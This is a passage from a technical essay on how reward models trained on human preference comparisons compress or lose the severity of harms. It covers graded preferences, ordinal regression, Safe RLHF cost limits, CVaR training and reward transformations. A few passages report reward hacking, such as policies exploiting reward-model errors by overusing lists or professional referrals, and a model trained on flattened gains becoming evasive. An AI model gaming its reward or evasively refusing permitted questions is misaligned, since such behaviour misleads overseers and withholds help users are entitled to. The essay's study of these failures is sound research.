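Noisy judgments are most useful in a chain of comparisons. For example, six answers to one question about a weapon might each enable an attack ten times as deadly as the one before, from one death to 100,000. Annotators would have to guess the death tolls from the answers, so they might judge the deadlier of two neighbouring answers to be worse only 88% of the time. Each step would then have a gap of 2, and the five steps would add up to a gap of 10 between the first answer and the last.

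A chain of 500 comparisons, 100 per step, would estimate the total to within about 1.4 at 95% confidence. Comparing the two extremes directly would produce one reversal in about 22,000 choices, so chains can separate harms that direct comparisons cannot.

However, the chain measures how easily annotators tell the answers apart. The gap in reward between one death and 100,000 is only five times the gap between one death and ten, although the increase in deaths is about 11,000 times as large. The reward is logarithmic in the death toll, much as in Fechner's law of sensation. So a chain avoids the ceiling but still compresses severity. To undo the compression, a developer would need to know how annotators' confusion depends on the number of deaths.

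### When annotators compare rare harms only with harmless answers

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons between an insult and a polite reply, and ten between help with a weapon and a refusal, and the harmless answer wins every time. This dataset lacks almost everything needed to infer how strongly raters prefer the harmless answer.

The comparisons contain no reversals, and one would be unlikely in ten comparisons even at a gap of 5. No chain of comparisons links the refusal to the full instructions either, because annotators never see a partly harmful answer between them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't determine the reward of a poem relative to that of a program. In the same way, if annotators never compare answers involving insults with answers involving weapons, the data don't determine their relative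 rewards.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows why comparing the two harms indirectly, by treating all harmless answers as equally good, works badly when one side nearly always wins. In the paper's example, applied to these harms, the harmless answer beats the insult 98% of the time. If it beats the help with a weapon 98.01% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would find the insult and the help about equally bad. If it wins 99.99% of the time, the model predicts that people would prefer the insult in 99.5% of choices. (The paper gives 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.) A change of about two percentage points, which ten comparisons could not detect, moves the prediction from a tie to near certainty.

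They also looked for this instability in a trained language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, one animal beat a second 99% of the time, the second beat a third at a rate that varied between runs, and the first and third were never compared. Fairly small changes in that rate could swing the model's preference between the first and third animals from one extreme to the other. Not all of the large swings occurred where the theory predicted them.

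That leaves generalisation, which could help or hurt. Suppose first that the network learns about insults and weapons separately, and that each comparison raises a gap by $1-\sigma(d)$ as before. The gap for the insult is about 9.2 after 10,000 comparisons, and the gap for help with a weapon is about 2.3 after ten. The reward model would then penalise the insult four times as heavily as the help with a weapon, only because insults are more common in the data.

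Suppose the network has an internal measure of harmfulness from its earlier training on text, and this measure is three times as high for help with a weapon as for an insult. If the reward falls in proportion to this measure, a gap of 5 for the insult comes with a gap of 15 for the weapon, even if annotators never compared answers about weapons. The reward model would then reflect severity, but that information would have come from the text, not the annotators. If the network's measure tracks rudeness instead, the insult would again get the larger penalty.

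In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) propose connectivity as a measure of how far a dataset leaves such questions open. Connectivity is low when two reward functions could agree closely on the training comparisons and still disagree on the answers in a test. In simulations that varied the quality of the losing answers, connectivity was low when those answers were too easy to beat, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. Harmful answers are very easy to beat when annotators compare them only with refusals.

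Their evidence from real data is less direct. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and tested them all on general-purpose requests.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mainly safety) | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (partly safety) | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| UltraFeedback (general) | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP (general) | 15.1 | 78.4% |

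The two datasets with an emphasis on safety did worst, but the test requests were mostly about other subjects, so the scores may only reflect that mismatch. Accuracy here also measures only whether a model orders two answers correctly, so a model could score 100% and still treat an insult as worse than help with a mass killing.

Some real datasets are less one-sided than the invented one. Anthropic's crowdworkers could be comparing two harmful responses, and OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers at once. Such data can contain the intermediate steps that a chain needs. For extreme harms, this requires that the model produce some answers that give partial help with a weapon, and that annotators know enough about weapons to judge which answer is more dangerous.

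## What "significantly better" adds to a comparison

A graded preference records how much better one answer is than another, so it could separate a spelling error from a lethal instruction even if the better answer wins every time. Whether it does depends on the scale's upper limit and how the loss uses the grades.

### How annotators grade a preference

For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators had to choose one of two answers and then one of the four grades. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered three grades in each direction and a seventh option, "neither response is valid". The same Nvidia team kept those seven options for HelpSteer3. Early Anthropic work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so workers could not record a tie. Annotators for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, could choose only "better" or "slightly better", and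 were instructed to use "slightly better" as little as possible.

Developers often discard the grade before training, which Lambert describes as the most common practice. Bai and colleagues did this, as did the AlpacaFarm researchers, who counted "slightly better" (about 18% of the choices) as a full preference. A reward model trained on such data has no more information about severity than one trained on choices without grades.

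Annotators also struggle to agree on grades. In HelpSteer2, three to five people graded most pairs, and their raw agreement was 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang, Bukharin and their colleagues then kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two levels. Agreement rose to 0.843.

This cleaning can remove the rating of the one annotator who noticed a severe harm. Suppose four annotators rate an answer about medicines better or slightly better than its rival because it is clearer, while a fifth sees that its dose is lethal and rates the rival "much better". The three most similar ratings all come from the annotators who missed the dose, so the lethal answer is still preferred. The option "neither response is valid" can also remove information about severity. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues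 removed any pair for which at least one annotator chose this option. Two dangerous answers to the same prompt are an obvious case for choosing it, so the dataset can lose pairs where an annotator could have recorded which of two harms is worse.

The same words may also mean different things to different groups of annotators. In three parts of HelpSteer3, graded by workers from one company, most grades cluster around "better" for one response or the other. In the multilingual part, graded through another company, they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its workers to give stronger judgements, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

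### Three ways to use the grade

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to put the grade into the loss. The plain Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is $-\ln\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is again the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's.

Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(d - m).$$

In one version, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the lower grades. A pair with the top grade needs a gap 3 units wider to reach the same loss as a pair with the bottom grade.

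For HelpSteer2, Wang, Bukharin and their co-workers multiplied the loss by a weight $w$ of 3, 2 or 1:

$$L_{\text{weight}} = -w \ln \sigma(d).$$

This has much the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the dataset three times.

The third method, which Afsharrad and colleagues trace to a 2024 report on Apple's language models, replaces the certain verdict with a probability $p$, called a soft label:

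$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-d).$$

Soft labels are typically 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the top grade down. They treat a stronger preference as a more certain one, but annotators may be quite sure of a trivial difference and unsure about a grave one. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), human graders' preferences differ on about 20–30% of the preference data, usually where the prompt is subjective, difficult or obscure. A question about an unfamiliar poison could well be both difficult and obscure.

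An annotator might compare two pairs of answers. In the first, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the answers are Canberra and Sydney. In the second, a user asks for a safe dose of a medicine, and one answer gives a lethal dose. The annotator would reasonably give the better answer the top grade in both cases, because Sydney is wrong and there is little else in that answer to judge. The table shows the effect of each loss on either pair when the current gap is 2. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens.

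| Loss | Value for the top grade | Loss, either pair | Push, either pair | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | none | 0.13 | 0.12 | never |
| Margin | 3 | 1.31 | 0.73 | never |
| Weight | 3 | 0.38 | 0.36 | never |
| Soft label | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 2.9 |

The three methods treat the top grade quite differently, but none of them can distinguish the lethal dose from the wrong capital. The grade is the only information from the annotator that reaches the loss, and it is the same in both cases.

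A soft label limits the reward gap, because the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which for the top grade means a gap of $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. If the network's earlier training on text had led it to score the lethal dose 10 units below the safe one, the soft label would shrink that gap towards 2.9, the same target as for the wrong capital. The margin and the weight would neither create such a wide gap nor shrink it.

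### Grades against frequency

Grades do help when the harms have different grades. In the previous calculation, the insult received a much larger penalty than help with a weapon only because it was more common, appearing in 10,000 comparisons rather than ten. Suppose annotators grade the harmless answer "better" than the insult and "significantly better" than the help with a weapon. Under the same simplifying assumptions, with each comparison moving the gap by the push, the gaps are as follows.

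| Loss | Insult, 10,000 comparisons | Help with a weapon, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Margin | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Weight | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Soft label | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The margin and the weight narrow the disproportion, but the insult still gets a larger penalty than the mass killing. Only the soft label reverses the order, because its limit stops the insult's gap from growing with every further comparison. So the method that caps the gap for the most extreme harms also best protects a rare harm from being outweighed by a common one. The protection is modest, since gaps of 2.0 for the mass killing and 1.7 for the insult hardly reflect the difference between them.

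The gains from using grades have been small. On Meta's test of helpfulness, the larger margin raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, and average accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9%. It also split the reward scores into a high cluster and a low one, nearly the opposite of a graded scale. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, it helped less at larger scale. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, HelpSteer2 reports scores of 92.7% with the weight and 91.5% with either the margin or the plain loss.

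*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) offers a reason for the small gains on the strongest preferences. It estimates the strength of each preference from the scores of several reward models, instead of asking annotators, and uses that estimate as the margin. On the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought only minor improvements because the score gaps were already large. Training loss on those pairs fell faster than on the rest while validation loss rose, a sign that the model was memorising them. Combining the margin with soft labels worked better.

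### Learning where each grade begins

The data don't determine whether a "significantly better" pair should have a margin of 3 rather than 2 or 30. Afsharrad and colleagues object to setting such numbers by hand and instead learn them with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method. In this model, annotators give a higher grade each time the reward gap passes another threshold, with some randomness in each judgement. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together.

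With thresholds $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$, the chances of the three grades in favour of the better answer are

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{slightly better}) &= \sigma(d - t_1) - \sigma(d - t_2),\\
P(\text{better}) &= \sigma(d - t_2) - \sigma(d - t_3),\\
P(\text{much better}) &= \sigma(d - t_3).
\end{aligned}$$

The remaining probability covers a tie and the grades in favour of the other answer. In the symmetric version, which did best overall, the same thresholds apply in both directions. The loss is $-\ln P$ for the grade the annotators gave.

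"Better" has both a lower and an upper threshold, but "much better" has only a lower one. As a made-up example, let $t_2$ be 1.5 and $t_3$ be 3.

| Reward gap | Loss if the grade is "better" | Loss if the grade is "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 7.25 | 0.0009 |

A grade of "better" is evidence that the gap is neither small nor huge, so the loss rises if the model predicts a small or huge gap. A grade of "much better" is evidence only that the gap is probably above 3. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss slightly, as does widening it to 100. The loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap widens, so no gap minimizes it, and this is equally true for the wrong capital and the lethal dose.

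The formula for the top grade is Meta's margin loss with $t_3$ in place of $m$. Ordinal regression therefore improves on the margin loss by learning where the top grade begins and by setting an upper limit on the grades below it. Like the top score on a rating scale, the top grade has no upper limit.

Grades extend the range of gaps over which comparisons carry information. At a gap of 5, annotators reverse a plain choice about once in 150 times, but about one grade in eight falls short of "much better", so counting those lower grades would reveal the size of the gap far sooner than counting reversals. At a gap of 8, only one grade in 150 falls short, which makes grades about as informative as plain choices are at 5. The top threshold therefore extends the range by 3 units. In the earlier chain of weapon answers, where 2 units stood for ten times as many deaths, 3 units would stand for about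 thirty times as many. That is a useful gain, but the step from one death to a million would need 12 units.

Even this gain requires many grades for the same pair. HelpSteer2 has three to five per pair, and averaging them into a single grade before training discards most of the information their spread could provide.

### What the reported gains measure

Afsharrad and colleagues trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2. One used plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores the grades, and the other used the symmetric ordinal method. On RewardBench, the plain model ranked the wrong answer first 433 times and the ordinal model did so 282 times, which is 35% fewer.

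Other methods that use the grades are a harder comparison for the symmetric method. It had the best average in 7 of the 12 tested combinations of starting model, training data and benchmark, but methods that use the grades as a margin, weight or soft label were sometimes ahead. Tests with deliberately corrupted grades suggest caution about differences of a few points, because RewardBench scores are quite noisy. Moving 75% of the training grades up or down by one level lowered the average on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.8%, but moving all of them gave an average of 84.6%.

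They take the stable scores as evidence that the method is robust. That's fair for annotators' calibration, but the stability also means that RewardBench is a poor test of whether a model has learned intensity, since it counts only which answer gets the higher reward. If scores hardly change when nearly every grade is wrong by a level, high scores aren't evidence that the model has learned the exact grades.

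The sizes of the mistakes look like better evidence. When a model puts the wrong answer first, the error margin is the amount by which that answer's reward exceeds the right one's. The mean error margin was 3.827 for the plain model and 0.501 for the ordinal one, which Afsharrad and colleagues describe as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. (Severity here means the model's confidence in a wrong ranking, not how bad a harm is.)

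But rewards from separately trained models may not be on the same scale. Doubling every reward in a model would double its error margins without changing any ranking. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, without a penalty on large thresholds, a model that already places every pair between the right thresholds can always lower its loss by scaling up its rewards and thresholds together, so the ordinal method includes such a penalty. In their experiments, the penalty also kept the rewards small, mostly within a few units of zero. The plain model had no thresholds, so it had no such penalty.

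The reported figures fit a change of unit fairly well. The plain model's largest errors were about 20 and the ordinal model's were about 2.5, each roughly five times that model's mean error. This doesn't prove that the ordinal model is no better calibrated. A fair test would divide each model's error margins by its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly. If that gap were 15 for the plain model and 2 for the ordinal model, for example, the two would be about equally confident in their mistakes.

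Predicting held-out grades avoids the problem of units, since the thresholds convert each gap back into a grade. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to models already trained with a margin, a weight or a soft label, and the best of these came within one level only 48.7% of the time.

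In HelpSteer2 as a whole, 22% of pairs average out to a tie and another 33% to "slightly better" in one direction or the other, so guessing "tie" every time would come within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model's 72.5% is clearly higher, so the model has learned something about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The finished models with added thresholds do not clearly beat the 55% baseline.

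The grades teach a reward model about gaps in the middle of the range. The model gets full credit for a top-grade pair if its gap falls anywhere in the top interval, so it could get full credit for giving the same gap of 4 to a pair where one answer names the wrong capital and a pair where one answer recommends a lethal dose. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and 93.4% of the strong preferences go with a difference of 3 or 4 points, which is nearly the whole scale. The comparison adds most when the two ratings are close. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

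Better predictions of these grades therefore provide little evidence about extreme harms, which the HelpSteer3 team tried to filter out of its data. Meta's safety data are more relevant, because both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs. Meta's safety reward model matched the annotators' choice in 59.9% of those pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and in 94.3% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Some pairs of unsafe answers may have been about equally bad, or hard for people to agree on. Still, the model was far better at separating safe answers from unsafe ones than at predicting which of two unsafe answers people thought was worse.

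## When lost severity changes what a model learns

Losing information about severity matters when training reduces one harm but increases another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone cannot determine whether such a trade is worthwhile. Ratings provide more information, but a bounded scale can still lead to the wrong choice.

### Two policies with the same harm score

Suppose a developer can train either of two policies, where a policy is a language model considered as a way of choosing answers. In every 10,000 conversations, policy A causes 30 moderate harms, while policy B causes 10 moderate harms and 10 extreme ones. Annotators rate a moderate harm 3 and an extreme harm 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The developer subtracts 1 from each rating, so a moderate harm scores 2 and an extreme harm scores 4. Their true severities, in arbitrary units, are 10 and 10,000.

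| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate harms | 30 | 10 |
| Extreme harms | 0 | 10 |
| Total points on the scale | 60 | 60 |
| Total true severity | 300 | 100,100 |

Policy B does more than 300 times as much harm as A, but its harm ratings are no worse. If B is slightly more helpful, perhaps because it refuses less often, training that rewards helpfulness and subtracts harm points will favour B.

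The scale counts one extreme harm as equal to two moderate ones, when its true severity is equal to 1,000. The developer doesn't need the exact ratio to choose correctly here, because any penalty for extreme harms above twice the moderate penalty favours A. But if B caused only one extreme harm along with its 10 moderate ones, it would score 24 points against A's 60, even though its true total would be 10,100 against 300. The extreme penalty would then have to be more than 20 times the moderate one to favour A. The rarer the extreme harm, the larger its penalty must be to change what training favours.

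### When order or a threshold is enough

If a system generates several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap, but only up to a point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, draw on a standard result about the policy that training aims for when it penalises drift from the starting model:

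$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $u$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the starting model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 1% of the time. The table shows how often the ideal trained policy would still give that answer.

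| Penalty relative to a harmless answer | Dangerous answer appears once in about |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5,400 attempts |
| 10 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 48 billion |

Raising the penalty from 20 to 10,000 would make no practical difference on this prompt. Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because one network has to answer every prompt, which reintroduces trade-offs between prompts.

A firm refusal rule also needs little information about severity. If a model refuses every request for help with weapons, it doesn't matter how much worse one weapon is than another. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) comes close to such a rule with a classifier that only separates safe answers from unsafe ones. An answer is labeled unsafe if it could cause harm or enable unlawful practices, whatever the user intended.

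But a classifier is sometimes unsure, and how sure it should be before the model refuses depends on severity. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs 1 unit and answering a harmful one costs $s$ units. If the chance that the request is harmful is $p$, refusing is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

If a harm has a severity of 10, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 9%. If the severity is 10,000, it should refuse when the chance is above 0.01%. A developer who uses the same cut-off for both will refuse far too many requests that risk the milder harm or answer far too many that risk the more severe one.

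A hard limit forbids any answer whose harm exceeds a threshold. If moderate and extreme harms both exceed it, a policy that meets the limit causes neither, even though the scale's ceiling hides how far extreme harms exceed the threshold.

### A separate limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) originally wanted a hard limit in *Safe RLHF*. They had crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a separate cost model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. Unlike an ordinary reward, this cost has a meaningful zero, which marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

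The first version of their objective was to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Nobody can easily guarantee that for every answer a model might give, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $C$ is the cost and $d$ is a margin that makes the limit stricter or looser. During training, a multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the policy is safe enough.

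After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the adjustable one, and none balanced the two goals as well.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) offer some support for keeping the two models separate. They trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Of the cases that at least one specialised model got right, the models trained on both goals got 62% right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This comparison sets a demanding standard, because two specialised models with opposite tendencies will between them get most cases right. The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero even when they chose correctly, though this may be because the scores of separately trained models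 are in different units.

Severity matters again when the limit applies to the average cost rather than to each answer, because the negative costs of safe answers can offset a catastrophe. If a harmless answer costs −5 and a moderately harmful one costs 5, Policy B exceeds an average limit of zero only when each extreme harm costs more than about 5,000. A cost model trained on comparisons is very unlikely to produce such a number, because the gaps between its scores reflect how consistently annotators choose one answer over another. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which presents a later method with the same kind of limit, assumes in its theory that even the true cost lies within a fixed bound. The theory allows a bound of any size, but it must be high enough to cover the worst harm the model could cause.

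The cost model may also misidentify what is harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the original cost model reacted more to keywords than to meaning. The paper's classifier is meant to fix this, but its safe-or-unsafe labels assign the same cost to an insult and a mass killing.

### The worst harm and the number in each tier

Adding up harm scores requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another, while taking the highest score requires only ranking them. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, used the highest score to evaluate medical advice. Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 5 in six categories, such as instructions about treatment and statements about doses. Examples anchored some of the scores, with "stop your insulin" at 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse at 1. An answer's overall risk was its highest category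 score, because Doshi argues that severity is ordinal and so can't be summed. A separate count recorded how many kinds of risk the answer contained.

The same rule picks policy A over policy B because A's worst rating is 3 and B's is 5. It doesn't help when both policies cause at least one extreme harm, because a policy that does so once in a million conversations has the same maximum rating as one that does so every day. Doshi compares models by their average risk, which ranges only from 1.24 to 1.43 across six models. A model that scored 5 on five of the 200 patient questions and 1 on the rest would average just 1.1.

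A maximum is also sensitive to mistakes, since a single wrong 5 sets the score. The judges agreed reasonably well in four of Doshi's categories (0.53 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly in the two that call for clinical judgement (0.19 and 0.31). Averaging the judges' scores first, as Doshi does, reduces the effect of a wrong 5, but also of a correct one. If one judge gives a lethal instruction a 5 and the other two give it a 1, the average is 2.3.

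Another option is to count harms separately in each severity tier. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave AI models notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis and suggested harmful next steps. Expert clinicians had rated how much harm each step could do. The table shows how often two of the models repeated the harmful steps.

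| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 59.3% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 37.7% |
| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% |

GPT-5 did better in every tier, so nobody has to decide how many mild harms equal a death. Policies A and B are harder to compare, because B causes fewer moderate harms and A causes fewer extreme ones. A developer could always give the top tier priority, which favours A, but then preventing one extreme harm would justify any number of moderate harms. The top tier also doesn't distinguish one death from a thousand, since "death" covers both.

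Rules based on maximums or tiers require a model that can at least rank harms by severity. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model to do this directly, using answers ordered by how severely they violate a guideline. The model ordered new pairs of answers much better than the alternatives did, mainly because of this training data, but the procedure that produced the data also produced most of the test pairs.

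Some developers set by hand how much more a severe harm counts than a mild one. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives an answer up to 1.5 points for safety on a harmful prompt but only up to 0.5 on a sensitive one. That three-to-one ratio would be enough to favour policy A in the original example, but not in the version where B causes a single extreme harm, which needs a ratio above 20. All harmful prompts also have the same maximum, so a request for help with shoplifting could count as much as one about a nerve agent.

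### Training on the worst outcomes

Risk-averse training improves a policy's worst results instead of its average. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance and is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ shrinks, CVaR approaches the single worst case.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* on a dataset of harmful requests, using a very small language model (70 million parameters). They compared policies trained with fixed values of $\alpha$ and also trained one whose $\alpha$ the user can adjust. A learned cost model scored the answers, and higher numbers in the table mean less harm.

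| Policy | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The two policies with fixed values are nearly equal over most of their answers but far apart on the worst fifth. Comparing only their averages would miss most of that difference. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that a standard safety benchmark reports average cost, and that the published benchmark results for one method are averages even though the method was designed to control the worst episodes.

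CVaR can separate policies A and B on the original 1 to 5 scale if the tail is narrow enough. This table gives the average points per conversation in tails of different sizes.

| Conversations in the tail | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 (0.1%) | 2 | 4 |
| Worst 20 (0.2%) | 2 | 3 |
| Worst 30 (0.3%) | 2 | 2 |
| Worst 1,000 (10%) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The policies tie again when the tail includes the worst 30 conversations or more. The smallest $\alpha$ that Liu and colleagues used was 10%, which is far too broad for a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations. They also calculate CVaR for each prompt and then average over prompts, so a prompt that reliably produces a catastrophe still counts for little if the prompt is rare.

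A narrower tail needs many more samples. A developer would need to generate about 10,000 answers to get ten in the worst 0.1%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward answers more often, so that rare failures contribute more updates. This only works for failures that the reward model scores low.

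CVaR still averages ratings within the tail. If two policies each cause ten extreme harms, with a severity of 10,000 under one policy and 10 million under the other, both policies score 4 in the worst 0.1%.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare policies by their whole distributions of cost. One policy dominates another if its cost is no higher at any quantile, so neither its median answer nor its worst 1% is worse. Dominance requires only the order of harms, because stretching the scale unevenly does not change which policy has the higher cost at a given quantile. But a ceiling on the scale can still hide a difference in the tail, and in many pairs of policies neither dominates the other.

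To make dominance trainable, Chittepu and colleagues add up the improvements over a reference policy across all quantiles and require the total to reach a minimum, optionally giving more weight to the worst quantiles. The total ignores any quantile that got worse, so in principle a policy could meet the minimum by improving many ordinary answers while its worst answers deteriorate. They acknowledge that their guarantee assumes no quantile gets worse, and say that such deterioration typically fades as training converges.

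Their policies started from a 3-billion-parameter model that gave safe answers 55% of the time, according to the cost model. Safe RLHF raised this to 93%, and the new method, with CVaR weighting, raised it to 97%. The CVaR version had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in the tail, but it had a higher cost on average and was less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate test that uses adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases, more harmful in 24.9%, and tied in the rest. Those figures varied by about seven points between training runs, so the difference is weak evidence that the CVaR version is less harmful.

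The costs still came from a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons. A better objective can focus training on the worst-scoring answers, but it can't recover differences in severity that are missing from the scores.

### Why developers bound rewards

Limiting how large rewards can grow helps guard against reward hacking, in which training exploits the reward model's errors. Training favors whatever answers the reward model scores highly, and a very high score may reflect either a very good answer or an error.

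Wang and colleagues found examples of this when they trained on unmodified rewards. Models trained to be helpful put more of their answers into lists, and models trained to be harmless kept telling people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Their remedy is to choose a reference answer that is good enough and transform the reward:

$$u = \ln \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the raw reward and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's reward. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". The formula follows from treating an answer as good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability of that preference, and the drift-penalised policy described earlier favours good answers in the right proportion if the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

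Far below the reference, the transformed reward falls one point for each point the raw reward falls. Above the reference, it flattens and never exceeds zero. Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about ten, although people would hardly notice the difference between the answers. With transformed rewards, the factor is 1.01.

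The protection against errors is larger still. If the reward model mistakenly scores an answer 10 points higher than an equally good reference, raw rewards with $\gamma$ at 1 would multiply the answer's odds against the reference by about 22,000, while the transformed reward would at most double them.

In tests with small models, training on transformed rewards gave better results at every level of drift from the starting model, as judged by larger models that training had not optimised against. Responses also contained fewer lists and referrals to professionals. Neither shifting the reward by the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid curve helped on its own.

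The transformation also changes how helpfulness and harmlessness combine. An answer with a 90% chance of being good on each measure has the same total raw reward as one with chances of 45% and 99%, because great strength on one measure makes up for weakness on the other. The transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The transformation helps with extreme harms because being more helpful than the reference can add at most 0.69 to the total, so a set of weapon instructions can't offset a large harm penalty, however useful it is to the person who asked.

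### Capping gains but not penalties

The log-sigmoid transformation already caps the gains from good answers and leaves penalties open-ended. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, went further and made the penalties steeper. They borrowed from economics the idea that a person with almost nothing gains far more from an extra unit than a rich person does. With the settings that worked best, a harmlessness reward $r$ becomes

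$$u = \begin{cases} \ln(r+1) & \text{if } r > 0,\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0. \end{cases}$$

| Raw reward relative to the reference or threshold | Log-sigmoid | Utility-inspired |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.0 | −20 |
| −5 | −5.0 | −10 |
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 1.8 |
| 10 | −0.00005 | 2.4 |

They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with this reward for harmlessness and an unchanged reward for helpfulness, and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum. An AI judge called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons ties and preferred the new model in 75% of the rest. The new model won 52% on helpfulness.

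Doubling the penalties without flattening the gains did nearly as well, with win rates of 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness. Flattening the gains alone produced a model that evaded questions and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons. The result may have more to do with how sensitive the training was to its settings, since one would expect steeper penalties to make a model more evasive.

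This method gives harm more weight relative to helpfulness, but doesn't change the weight of extreme harms relative to moderate ones. If the harms in the opening example have rewards of −2 and −4, doubling turns them into −4 and −8, and policies A and B still tie, at 120 instead of 60. A curve that is steeper at the bottom would favour A, but the ratings don't determine how steep it should be, and no curve can separate harms that received the same rating.

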